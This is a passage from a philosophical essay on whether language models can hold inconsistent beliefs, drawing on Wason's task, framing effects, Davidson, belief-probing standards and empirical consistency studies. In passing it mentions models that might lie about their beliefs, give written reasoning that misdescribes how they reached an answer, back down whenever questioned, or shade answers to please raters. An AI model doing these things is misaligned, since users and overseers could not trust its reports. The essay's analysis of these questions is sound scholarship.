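Stich objects that people might differ in their competence at reasoning, just as they differ in the language they speak. If so, Cohen's method would produce several theories of good reasoning and no way to choose between them. Choosing the majority's wouldn't help, because most people may reason badly about some things. Stich's example is that most people's predictions ignore regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. This objection seems right. Cohen gets his conclusion from the way he defines the rules,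 so we can't use it to decide whether a particular subject has contradicted herself. The distinction between competence and performance is still useful without his argument, because we can test whether a subject does better with more time, or with a pencil and paper.

### Sound reasoning from another interpretation

Stenning and van Lambalgen argue in a later book, *Human Reasoning and Cognitive Science*, that psychologists have neglected how people frame a problem before they solve it. They distinguish reasoning *to* an interpretation from reasoning *from* one. In Wason's task, a subject reasons to an interpretation when she works out what "if", "one side" and "true" mean, and from it when she works out which cards to turn. She may give an unexpected answer because she interpreted the rule differently, even though she reasoned well from her interpretation.

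Several of the common answers are in fact correct for some reading of the rule:

| How a subject might read the rule | Cards she should turn | Share choosing them |
|---|---|---|
| A vowel on either side means an even number on the other | A and 7 | 4% |
| A vowel on the visible side means an even number on the hidden side | A | 33% |
| As in the row above, and a visible even number also means a hidden vowel | A and 4 | 46% |
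| On every card, a vowel and an even number always go together | all four | rare |

Another 7% chose A, 4 and 7, which isn't correct on any of these readings. In 1997, Guy Gebauer and Donald Laming gave each subject the task six times and let them turn over the cards they chose. The subjects made almost the same choices each time, and Gebauer and Laming concluded that the great majority were reasoning soundly from one of the four readings.

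Stenning and van Lambalgen's own results count against this conclusion. They gave 81 students one of four wordings of the rule. One wording said that if there is a vowel on the back of the card, there is an even number on the face. The right answer is then to turn only the 7, yet only three of the eighteen students given this wording left both letter cards alone. The eighteen students' choices looked just like those of the students given the other wordings. If they had been reasoning soundly from what the rule said, such a large change in wording should have changed their answers.

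Stenning and van Lambalgen therefore interviewed 29 subjects as they worked, and found that the same choice could have very different causes. One student turned over the 7, found an A, and said it didn't affect the rule, which she seems to have understood as allowing exceptions. Another said an E behind the 5 would make the rule false, but still wouldn't choose the 5. A third first ticked A and 7, the textbook answer to Wason's original task, because she had briefly mistaken 1, 3 and 5 for even numbers. When the interviewer corrected her, she changed her answer to A and 4.

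In these interviews, the student who allowed exceptions was probably answering a different question, and the one who misremembered the even numbers had made a slip. But the student who wouldn't choose the 5 understood what the other side of that card could show. Stenning and van Lambalgen note that almost everyone, when asked directly about a card with A and 7, recognises that it breaks the rule. People have difficulty using this knowledge to choose cards, and a different reading of the rule doesn't fully explain that difficulty. *Cognitive bias in large language models* extends the same kind of defence to language models, using Wason's task as one of its cases.

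### A framing effect

Other experiments are harder to reinterpret. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. They described the programmes to one group by the number who would be saved, and to another by the number who would die.

| Wording | Sure programme | Chose it | Gamble | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
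| Saved | 200 saved | 72% | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are | 28% |
| Die | 400 die | 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die, so the programmes are the same under both wordings. Nobody in this experiment gave two conflicting answers, because each person saw only one wording. But Tversky and Kahneman assigned people to comparable groups, so we can work out how many would have given conflicting answers. At least 72 − 22 = 50% of people, allowing for sampling error, would choose the sure programme under the "saved" wording and the gamble under the "die" wording. (The Robert Penn Warren Center, a humanities centre at Vanderbilt University, reports that Alaina Talboy and Elizabeth Fuller found the same pattern in language models in 2023.)

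Defending these people requires finding a difference in meaning between the wordings. David Mandel found one in 2014. People may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, which would make the sure programme better under the first wording. In his experiments, the effect disappeared when the numbers were explicitly exact. But Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin found in 2016 that the effect persisted when they removed the ambiguity, so Mandel's reading probably explains only part of it.

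Kahneman and Tversky also reported in 1984 that people were puzzled by their own conflicting answers. Even after rereading the problems, these people wanted to avoid the risk under one wording and take it under the other, but they also wanted to be consistent. Their acceptance of the standard that their preferences violated is strong evidence of a real inconsistency. It fits Davidson's view that irrationality is inconsistency by the agent's own standards.

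### When charity excuses everything

An interpreter determined to find people rational can always do so. If a subject makes the same mistake every time, the interpreter can say she understood the question differently. If she makes it only sometimes, he can call it a lapse. Grigoriadou finds these two explanations behind both Davidson's account of rationality and Stenning and van Lambalgen's. Each explanation is reasonable by itself, but if we can choose between them after seeing the answers, no result could count as irrational.

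Daniel Dennett deliberately went further. According to Stich, Dennett held that we can describe someone as having beliefs only by assuming that she is fully rational, so when she contradicts herself, no description of what she believes is stable. Stich replies that we describe people's inconsistent beliefs all the time. Wason's subjects understood the task, believed that they had to turn over the A and 4 cards, and defended that belief vigorously. Stich's own view, which is close to Grandy's principle of humanity, is that we attribute beliefs to others by assuming that they are similar to us, so we can attribute to them any mistake we can imagine making ourselves.

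Stich's proposal sensibly limits charity in interpreting people, since most of us can easily imagine choosing the 4 card. It is less helpful with language models, which often make mistakes no person would. A better limit for both is to require that a proposed interpretation predict something besides the answer it is meant to justify. If students are reading Wason's rule as a claim about the visible side, changing which side it mentions should change their choices. It didn't, so that interpretation failed the test.

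### Browning and Theunissen's proposal

*The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (Browning and Theunissen, 2026) compares the puzzle of impressive yet seemingly irrational language models with a problem social scientists face when studying unfamiliar cultures. The best-known case is Edward Evans-Pritchard's work on the Azande of central Africa. The Azande he studied believed that a man inherits witchcraft from his father. It seems to follow that if one man is a witch, so are all the men of his clan, but they didn't accept this. When Evans-Pritchard pointed out the inconsistency, they neither revised their beliefs nor defended them, and he called their indifference irrational.

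Peter Winch replied in 1964 that the Azande weren't trying to build a theory of witchcraft, so Evans-Pritchard was wrong to judge their beliefs as one. *Zande Sorites* (2014) instead defends the Azande by claiming that the argument about inheritance has the form of a sorites. In a sorites, small, plausible steps lead to an absurd conclusion, such as that one grain of sand makes a heap. Most people accept the steps and reject the conclusion, and we don't call them irrational for it.

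Reasons aren't always the best explanation, however. Stich quotes the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross on an Azande treatment for ringworm that used fowl droppings. Nisbett and Ross suggest that people believed in it because the droppings look like the infection, rather than because trial and error had shown that it worked, as a charitable anthropologist might suppose. The resemblance would then cause the belief without being good evidence for it.

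Browning and Theunissen argue that pragmatic, pluralist approaches from the social sciences can help us understand language models. A pragmatic approach judges an explanation by how well it serves the purpose at hand, and a pluralist one allows different kinds of explanation for different behaviour. They think these approaches help us see when it is appropriate to call a model's behaviour irrational and explain it in non-rational terms. We then don't have to decide once and for all whether a model is a reasoner.

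In the rain example, if the model was counting drizzle as dry when it planned the party, its reasons explain both answers. If the word "party" simply makes optimistic answers more likely, the explanation is non-rational, and we could test it by asking about a funeral on the same day. A non-rational explanation doesn't settle whether the model is irrational or arational. Carlos's belief that he would pass his driving test also had a non-rational cause, and he was irrational because norms of belief applied to him.

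The weakness of a pragmatic approach is that people have different purposes. An engineer who wants to fix the model may care only about the effect of the word "party", while a user deciding whether to trust its advice may do better to ask what the model believes about the weather. Both explanations may be useful, but neither person's purpose determines whether the model has two conflicting credences.

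### Telling the explanations apart

An experimenter can start by clarifying the question. For the rain model, she could say in both tasks that a dry day has no rain at all, not even drizzle. If the answers then agree, the model had probably understood "dry" differently in the two tasks. If they still conflict, she needs to check that the model took in the definition, since the students in Stenning and van Lambalgen's experiment ignored large changes of wording. She could ask it whether a day with ten minutes of drizzle counts as dry, much as they had subjects choose or write paraphrases of the rule.

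She can also show the agent both answers and ask whether it stands by them. If it understood the questions differently, it should be able to explain how in a way that fits its other answers. If it withdraws an answer, it may have made a slip, or it may have had conflicting beliefs until it saw them together. If it understands the conflict and keeps both answers, as some of Wason's subjects did, a different reading of the questions is a much less plausible explanation.

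This test needs a control with language models, because a model may back down whenever someone questions it. The experimenter should also show it pairs of answers that agree, and see whether it withdraws those too. A model may also talk about revising its view without revising it. *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (Muhammad, 2026) presented a model with a finding that contradicted one of its premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it didn't clearly withdraw anything.

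Repeating the questions shows whether a conflict was just a slip. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different numbers. Suppose the rain model's credence in rain averages 0.6 in both tasks, and single answers vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between one forecast and one plan then has a standard deviation of

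√(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14,

and if the variation follows a normal curve, about one pair in six will differ by 0.2 or more. A single pair of answers is therefore weak evidence. If the experimenter instead asks each question 50 times in separate conversations, the difference between the averages has a standard error of only 0.02. A gap of 0.2 between those averages would almost certainly be systematic.

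A systematic gap could still arise because the model reads the question differently in the two tasks. Stenning and van Lambalgen raise a similar doubt about Gebauer and Laming's six repetitions, since subjects may repeat a choice just to seem consistent. The experimenter should therefore repeat the clarified questions too. If the gap of 0.2 remains, and the model correctly classifies days with drizzle in both tasks, an ambiguity about "dry" can't explain it.

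## Whether norms of consistency apply to language models

Even if the gap between the rain model's forecast and its plan remains after all these checks, it makes the model irrational only if the model has credences that ought to agree. "The model" can refer to several things, and an interpreter has to choose one before she can say which answers conflict.

### Weights, characters and conversations

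Someone interpreting a language model could ascribe beliefs to its trained weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. The same weights produce text for every user and can continue a flat-earther's blog as readily as an astronomer's lecture. If everything they produced expressed a belief, those beliefs would constantly contradict each other. The interpreter therefore has to look for stored information that underlies the different texts.

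She could instead interpret the assistant, the character that a company trains a chatbot to play. Its lines in a story don't express its views, but its sincere answers do, whichever user it is talking to. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in 2023 that chatbots play roles, and gave an example from the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers a user's questions about it. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Each version of the conversation is consistent, but the versions conflict.

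An interpreter could also treat each conversation as a separate believer. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a model begins every new conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier ones. (Many chatbots now receive notes about earlier conversations, which makes the separation less sharp.)

| What she interprets | What has to agree | Do 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for dry conflict? |
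|---|---|---|
| The weights | Stored information, whatever role the model is playing | Yes, if both figures come from stored information |
| The assistant | Its sincere answers in all conversations | Yes |
| One conversation | The sincere answers in that conversation | Only if it includes both tasks |

In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) distinguish a model such as GPT-5 from its many running instances, and hope their argument does not depend on the difference. But the difference matters a lot for consistency. If the forecast and the plan came from separate conversations, an interpreter who treats each conversation as a separate believer could compare the two conversations to Christensen's married couple, who are allowed to disagree. She could then require every believer to be completely consistent and still find no fault with the rain model.

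But this comparison is too generous to the model. The husband and wife have had different lives, whereas the two conversations started from the same weights and weather data and differed only in the user's request. If dispositions count, as Egan thinks they do, the conflicting dispositions were both present at the start of each conversation. A better test is to ask about the party after the forecast, in the same conversation. If the model now gives a dry day 0.3, it is at least carrying its first answer forward. If it still gives 0.5, it is inconsistent even if we interpret only that conversation.

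For most purposes the assistant seems the best choice. Users rely on it from one conversation to the next, and its makers train it to behave as a single character. The rain model's two answers then have to agree, if the assistant has credences at all.

### Davidson on computers

In two 1990 essays, Davidson discussed whether computers think. *Turing's Test* is about Alan Turing's proposal that an interrogator exchange typed messages with a person and a computer and try to tell which is which. Davidson simplified the test so that the interrogator faces one object and has to decide whether it is thinking. If it gives sensible answers in English, she has good reason to believe that thought is responsible for them, but the thought may be the programmer's. She can't tell what the object itself means, because she can't see how its words are connected with things in the world.

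Davidson therefore wanted the interrogator to watch the object respond to things she can also see. Even then, someone might simply have programmed a computer to produce "That's a dog" whenever a dog is nearby. We assume that a person who says this learned the word through experience of dogs. Davidson thought a computer with no such history couldn't mean *dog* by "dog", and that we would have no reason to think it meant anything.

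*Representation and Interpretation* adds that being good at one task isn't enough for thought. An airline's computer can tell us that a flight leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30. It doesn't know this, Davidson argues, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Similarly, to want to win at chess, a player needs some idea of what winning is in general, along with other desires that can compete with the desire to win. Davidson saw no reason in principle why an artefact couldn't have all this.

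A current language model can explain what a flight is and which day follows Tuesday, so this second obstacle looks much smaller than it did in 1990. Like Ludwig's example of the gun in the drawer, the argument shows that a believer needs many other attitudes, but not that they must all be consistent with one another.

Whether a language model lacks a link to the world is harder to assess. People who had met dogs wrote much of the text about dogs that a model learns from, so its use of "dog" is causally connected to dogs. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2023 that because meaning depends on such outside connections, a language model's words can refer to things. Davidson says only that a thought about squid must "somehow" trace back to squid, and a person who has merely read about squid can think about them. But that person has seen other animals and the sea, and Davidson thought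 an artefact had to learn from its own interactions with the world to have thoughts. By that standard, a model that has learned only from text has no thoughts about the weather, so its inconsistent figures of 0.7 and 0.5 would not make it irrational.

### Interpreting a system from the inside

Other philosophers, called interpretationists, hold that a system has beliefs and desires as long as attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald apply interpretationism to language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). A language model may pass on meanings that authors gave their words, as a library does, but it can also make up a name for something new and keep using it for that thing. No author had given the name that meaning. If the model has beliefs and intentions, a simple explanation is that it intends the name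 to refer to that thing. Lederman and Mahowald don't claim that this would make the model conscious or intelligent. Simon Goldstein and Lederman have since used interpretationism to ask what ChatGPT wants.

Interpretationism could support requiring consistency everywhere or only within a task, depending on how a system behaves. If a credence of 0.7 in rain explains a model's forecast and a credence of 0.5 explains its plan, a single credence of 0.6 explains neither. An interpretationist may then attribute a different credence in each task, as long as doing so also predicts behavior beyond those two answers.

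In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) gives the interpreter more evidence than Davidson did, whose interpreter had only behaviour. In a 1974 reply to Davidson, David Lewis imagined interpreting a man called Karl from all the physical facts about him, including those about his brain. Nobody can do this for a person, but researchers can read every weight in a language model, record what happens inside it as it runs, and alter any part to see what changes. Chalmers proposes that they use this access to build a "thought log" of a system's attitudes. In one of his sample entries, a chess program assigns a credence of 0.8 to winning if it makes a certain move.

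Chalmers also describes an experiment that shows both the promise and the difficulty of this approach. Kevin Meng and colleagues altered the weights of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to see the tower, the altered model recommended going to Rome, so the change affected more than one sentence. But when later researchers prompted such a model with "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The new information was available for only some questions, as with Jack, who could say where Beatrice Ogden lived but not who lived in her apartment.

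Evidence from inside the rain model could show whether it has one credence or two. It might have a single internal estimate of the chance of rain, which a request about a party raises or lowers just before it answers. We could then say it has one credence and misreports it when planning. Or it might form a separate estimate for each task. Both possibilities can produce the same answers, so we may not be able to tell them apart from behaviour alone. The reasoning that the model writes out before answering can't settle the matter alone either, because, as Chalmers notes, such reasoning often misdescribes how the model reached its answer.

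Chalmers distinguishes standing attitudes, which a network stores in its weights, from active ones, which occur in its activity at a particular time. He suggests that when a model's verdict depends on how it is prompted, the model makes different judgments at different times and has no stable belief. On this account the rain model has no standing credence in rain, so it can't have two conflicting ones. But lacking a settled view can also be a fault. We would criticise a forecaster who used the same data to give one caller a 0.7 probability of rain and the next 0.5, even if she had no standing opinion between calls.

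Chalmers also defines a broader class of attitudes that even a thermostat can have, to avoid arguments about whether AI systems have minds. A thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70. Such attitudes are useful for predicting what a system will do. But a thermostat is neither rational nor irrational, so having these attitudes isn't enough to show that a system ought to be consistent.

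### What training aims at

Hofweber and colleagues think that norms of consistency apply to only some language models, depending on the goal of each model's training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token, roughly the next word, in a vast collection of text. After this stage, the model's internal states work as they should if they help it predict text well. They may include an accurate picture of the world, but a false picture would work equally well if it predicted the text equally well. Since a false belief is defective just because it is false, Hofweber and colleagues conclude that these states aren't beliefs.

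They add that such a model has no reason to be consistent, because the text it learns from isn't. If half the authors in its training data say that a treatment works and half say it doesn't, a good predictor should be ready to continue either way. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions, however confusing their evidence may be.

Most chatbots receive further training in which people rate their answers. If the raters reward truthful answers, then representing the truth becomes part of the function of the model's internal states, and those states can be beliefs. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so if the model's beliefs aim at truth, a norm of consistency applies to them. Hofweber and colleagues think that giving a model a camera, or training it on text chosen for being true, might have the same effect.

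For credences they rely on an argument that James Joyce published in 1998. If a believer aims at truth, her credences should be close to 1 for true propositions and close to 0 for false ones. The Brier score measures how far off they are by adding up the squares of the distances, so lower scores are better. Here are the scores for the rain model and for a coherent alternative:

| Tomorrow | Rain 0.7, dry 0.5 | Rain 0.6, dry 0.4 |
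|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 |
| Dry | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

The coherent credences do better by 0.02 whatever the weather. Joyce proved that any incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is certain to be more accurate, and that no coherent set has such an alternative. Unlike the argument from a sure loss, this one doesn't require the model to bet or to have a single account. But it still adds up the errors from both tasks as one believer's errors, so it applies only if the thing we are interpreting did both tasks.

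The claim that a model trained only on prediction has no beliefs is open to doubt. Humans have beliefs even though evolution selected our brains for reproduction, and a false picture of the world would have served just as well if it left us with as many descendants. Herrmann and Levinstein use the same comparison against people who think that a system trained to predict words can't track truth. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that evolution gave perception the function of being accurate because accuracy helped our ancestors survive. But then training on text might give a model's internal states the same function, because accuracy helps the model predict what people write. Hofweber and colleagues' argument is more convincing about consistency, because predicting text includes reproducing both sides of a disagreement.

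They also acknowledge that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. This weakens the link to truth without removing it, and human teachers have the same limitation.

If the norm comes from training for truthfulness, it applies to every answer the model was trained to give truthfully. The truth about tomorrow's weather doesn't depend on why someone asks, so if developers trained the rain model to be truthful both when forecasting and when planning, its answers ought to agree. But if raters judged its plans only by how pleased the hosts were, the 0.5 it gave when planning might be encouragement rather than a credence, in which case it wouldn't have to agree with the forecast. So this argument supports requiring consistency across tasks, with exceptions that depend on how developers trained the model.

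Even a model trained to be truthful first learned to predict inconsistent text. Hofweber and colleagues say that when such a model contradicts itself, we can't easily tell whether it is being irrational or has learned its data well. They suggest training models on text with a known degree of inconsistency. This would help show how much the norm of consistency influences a model, but it wouldn't change what the norm requires. Someone who learned history from contradictory textbooks may have a good excuse for her contradictory beliefs, but she still ought to resolve them.

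### Measuring credence by assent

Hofweber and colleagues also need a way to find a model's credences, because the probabilities it computes are for tokens and not for propositions. They consider how it would answer the question "Is it the case that p?" Let as(p) be the total probability of all the answers that amount to yes, such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed", and ds(p) the total for answers that amount to no. Then

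cr(p) = as(p) / [as(p) + ds(p)].

Suppose someone asks the rain model whether it will rain tomorrow. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.50 and other forms of agreement 0.06, so as(p) is 0.56. Answers that amount to "no" total 0.24, and the remaining 0.20 goes to replies like "I can't predict the weather". The model's credence in rain is therefore 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.7. Using the probability of "yes" alone would give too low a figure, because it would leave out other ways of agreeing and count evasive replies against the proposition.

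The formula allows a model's credences to be incoherent. If someone asks the same model whether it's true that it won't rain, agreement and disagreement might each have a probability of 0.40, which makes its credence in no rain 0.5. A coherent model would be as ready to agree that it won't rain as to deny that it will. Hofweber and colleagues treat this as a norm that a model can violate, not as part of the definition of credence. But the violation might also come from a general tendency to say yes, which would raise the model's apparent credence in both rain and no rain. An experimenter could check for this by asking about coin tosses and seeing whether the model's credences in heads and tails also add up to more than 1.

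A deeper problem is that the formula can give different numbers when the question is reworded. It might give 0.7 for "Is it the case that it will rain tomorrow?" and 0.6 for "Will it rain tomorrow?", although both ask about the same proposition. A credence function has to assign one number to each proposition, so if the wording changes the number, the formula is measuring the model's response to a sentence. Using only the official wording would be arbitrary. Giving the model a separate credence for each wording would make it impossible to find the model inconsistent, as would dividing its behaviour into ever smaller tasks.

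It seems better to try many wordings and treat the credence as a range. If the forecasting answers vary from 0.65 to 0.75 for rain, they imply 0.25 to 0.35 for a dry day. Planning answers from 0.45 to 0.55 for a dry day would show a conflict between the tasks that wording can't explain. If the two ranges overlapped, we couldn't be sure of a conflict. The instructions before the question also matter. The formula measures how the model responds in a fresh conversation if nothing comes before the question, and how it responds while planning if the question follows a request for party advice.

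Hofweber and colleagues restrict their account to "revealed" belief, because a model that had learned to lie would give answers that differed from its beliefs. This is one reason to look for beliefs inside the model too.

### Standards for finding beliefs inside a model

Suppose researchers find some pattern in a model's activity that seems to distinguish sentences it takes to be true from sentences it takes to be false. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether the pattern represents belief:

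- Accuracy: on subjects where the model should know the facts, the pattern mostly marks true sentences as true.
- Coherence: the beliefs read from it are roughly consistent, extend to combinations such as "p and q", and don't change when someone rewords a sentence.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading beliefs works on different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
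- Use: the model relies on the pattern when deciding what to output.

Each standard helps with a weakness in the others. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a program to read beliefs from a model's activity, and it was highly accurate on their sentences. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that its accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they included sentences with "not". The program had apparently learned to detect something that only accompanied truth in the original sentences. Coherence isn't enough either, because aVprogram that detected the property "most Westerners believe this" might also pick out a fairly consistent set of sentences. To test whether the model uses the pattern of activity that the program reads, researchers can alter that pattern. If they make a model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false and it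 then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain, the pattern probably guided its advice.

Uniformity is about how a model represents truth, so it differs from the global requirement, which is about what the model takes to be true. A model could represent truth the same way everywhere and still treat rain as likely when forecasting and unlikely when planning. Another could represent truth with one pattern for claims about cities and a different one for claims about numbers without contradicting itself. Uniformity matters to the dispute because it gives researchers a common way to read a model's beliefs, which lets them compare tasks. Without it, they are in the position of Davidson's interpreter when she couldn't tell whether "dry" meant the same in the forecast and the plan.

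Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four standards as matters of degree, and they call uniformity a pragmatic requirement that makes beliefs easier for us to find. They cite some evidence against strong uniformity from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found in 2023 that a model seemed to represent truth differently for plain and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a model that tracked truth in this piecemeal way would still have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of belief. They also expect better methods to reveal more uniformity. This is a good reason not to make uniformity a condition of having beliefs, since a model can't acquire beliefs just because researchers invent a better way to read them.

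The coherence standard is closer to what Davidson required. Herrmann and Levinstein say it lets us understand a model as having roughly one view of the world, and they compare it to Davidson's claim that isolated, conflicting states wouldn't be beliefs. They allow the standard to be met by degrees, so a model with a few conflicts between tasks can still have beliefs, but attributing beliefs to it becomes less helpful as the conflicts multiply.

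### Whether a thinker must be rational

Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang draw a harsher conclusion in *Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think* (2024), to which Gottlieb and colleagues reply. Their argument is short:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models don't think.

They call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or support its conclusion. They defend the first premise by imagining something that never responds correctly to its evidence. They say it would be better to conclude that it isn't a thinker than that it is an extraordinarily irrational one. They defend the second premise by arguing that a language model's starting beliefs would all be about patterns of words. In their view, a belief about which word usually follows "the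 capital of France is" doesn't support a conclusion about France.

The second premise seems weak even if the claim about starting beliefs is right. Patterns in what informed people write can support conclusions about France, just as tracks in the snow can support a conclusion about deer.

Gottlieb and colleagues argue against the first premise. Being irrational involves making incorrect inferences, which are still inferences, and making inferences is a kind of thinking, so anything irrational thinks. A teacher who finds a bad inference in a student's homework still takes the student to have made an inference.

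This shows that a thinker can make some bad inferences, which Stoljar and Zhang never denied. It doesn't show that most of a thinker's inferences could be bad, just as some of a country's banknotes can be forgeries but not all of them. Gottlieb and colleagues have a better argument when they suggest that a mind could have a bad rule built in, such as inferring "it rained" from "the ground is wet" and "if it rained, the ground is wet". A follower of Davidson would doubt that a mind with only such rules could understand "if", for the reason Ludwig gave about Stich's imaginary people.

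Whoever is right, Stoljar and Zhang's standard of rationality does little to test consistency across tasks, because it counts correct inferences one at a time. The rain model could meet it by inferring everything correctly from 0.7 in one task and from 0.5 in the other.

Gottlieb and colleagues then suggest that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. Someone who has been sick after eating lutefisk may feel ill whenever she smells it, even if she learns that poison in the sauce was to blame. The association will fade only if she repeatedly smells lutefisk without getting sick, or if something pleasant begins to accompany the smell. Gottlieb and colleagues propose that a mental transition is associative, and therefore arational, if we can directly change it only in ways like these and not by giving reasons.

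Gottlieb and colleagues argue that training changes language models in just these ways. If a model has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously", training on text where other words follow "sleep" will gradually weaken the connection. Low ratings discourage an answer much as a shock collar discourages a dog from leaving the yard. They also think that a model can't act for a reason a user gives it in conversation, even though it will often change its answer in response. Its weights stay fixed while it talks, and they think that its beliefs, if it has any, depend on its weights. So it can't come to believe what the user tells it, and it can't act for a reason that it doesn't believe.

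This last step assumes that a belief has to be stored permanently. Chalmers's distinction between standing and active attitudes suggests otherwise, and Herrmann and Levinstein think that a model may update its beliefs temporarily during a conversation. A patient who can't form lasting memories can still follow an argument and change her mind, even if she forgets the argument an hour later. So the fixed weights don't show that a model is insensitive to reasons. A more informative test is whether it responds differently to good and bad reasons for the same change.

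If Gottlieb and colleagues are nonetheless right, the rain model didn't reason at all, so it didn't reason badly in either task. A norm of consistency could still apply to it if it has beliefs and its training aims them at truth, because that norm applies to the beliefs themselves, not to how the model moves between them. But pointing out to the model that 0.7 and 0.5 add up to 1.2 couldn't make it comply, so its developers would have to retrain it.

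## What tests of language models across tasks have found

Researchers can measure how consistent a model's answers are without first deciding whether it has beliefs. Six studies have done this with very different methods. Some asked the same question many times or compared answers to related questions, and only a few compared a model's responses on different tasks, as the rain example does. All six tested models from 2025 or earlier. Current models are much more capable, so the figures are better evidence of the forms inconsistency can take than of how common it is today.

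### The same question asked again

A model may disagree with itself even when nothing about the question changes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally put each question to a model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. Bias is the part that comes from favouring the same wrong answer every time, and variance is the part that comes from giving different answers on different runs:

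error = bias² + variance.

The researchers use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of total error that comes from variance, a measure unrelated to the rules of probability. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on software bugs and on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety.

The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each science question at the median reasoning length. The longer half had clearly more error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. The pattern is therefore not fully explained by hard questions taking longer.

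When a model has to pick one option, varied answers might just express uncertainty, as when someone who can't decide between two options picks a different one each day. Hägele and colleagues instead asked the leading models for a probability for each option, so those models could have expressed their uncertainty the same way every time. When the answers still vary a lot, the most likely explanation is that the model has no stable belief. Sonnet 4, for example, answered one question about being disconnected differently almost every time.

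This study tests neither the bounded nor the global requirement, because it never compares answers to different questions. A model that always gave rain a probability of 0.7 in its forecast and a dry day 0.5 in its plan would have no variance, and averaging its answers would still give 0.7 and 0.5. When Hägele and colleagues averaged n answers from o4-mini, the variance fell by a factor of about n and the bias did not change.

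### Choices among goods and outcomes

Economists have a standard test of whether many choices of the same kind are consistent. Suppose meat costs 1 point a unit and tomatoes cost 2, and a shopper spends 100 points on 20 units of meat and 40 of tomatoes. The prices are then swapped, and she buys 40 units of meat and 20 of tomatoes. Each time she could have bought the other basket for 80 points, so each choice implies she prefers the basket she took, and the two choices contradict each other. The score is the fraction to which her budgets would have to shrink for the contradiction to disappear. Her choices score 0.8, and perfectly consistent choices score 1.

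Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, and to 347 Americans. Each set of 25 budgets concerned one subject, such as meat and tomatoes, and the model completed each set 100 times. The test is hard to pass by luck, since 99.9% of simulated shoppers who chose at random contradicted themselves.

They then made two changes for the model. In one, they stated prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", which left the budgets the same. In the other, they offered a list of eleven baskets instead of a free choice. The table gives the average scores.

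| Subject | People | Model | Model, prices reworded | Model, eleven baskets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself or a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

People's scores fell with these changes too, though by less.

Because each set gets its own score, the test covers only the bounded requirement. A model could score 1 under both wordings and still make different choices from the same budgets. Another result from Chen and colleagues suggests that GPT-3.5 chose differently. Under the original wording, it nearly always bought less of a good when the good's relative price rose, with average correlations between relative price and relative quantity from −0.95 to −0.99. With the prices reworded, the correlations were −0.05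 for risky assets and +0.27 for money shared with a stranger.

Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's responses to price were flatter and disordered under the new wording. If the model had consistently misread "Y points = 1 unit" as Y units for a point, it would have bought more of whatever was expensive, and the correlations would have been close to +1. Chen and colleagues suggest that it fell back on splitting its points evenly, since "50-50" is a common phrase in writing about sharing. So GPT-3.5 probably had no stable preferences that carried over from one wording to the other.

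Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested consistency over a much wider range of choices. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They then measured how often preferences among three outcomes were circular, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Random choices would be circular a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The largest models' preferences were circular less than 1% of the time.

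That is impressive, but part of the method hides one kind of inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, it will choose the kayak over a horse in one order and the horse over the kayak in the other. The pooled result is 50% each, which looks like indifference. Pooling is a sensible way to find an underlying preference despite the effects of presentation, but it is less sensible for checking whether the answers agree.

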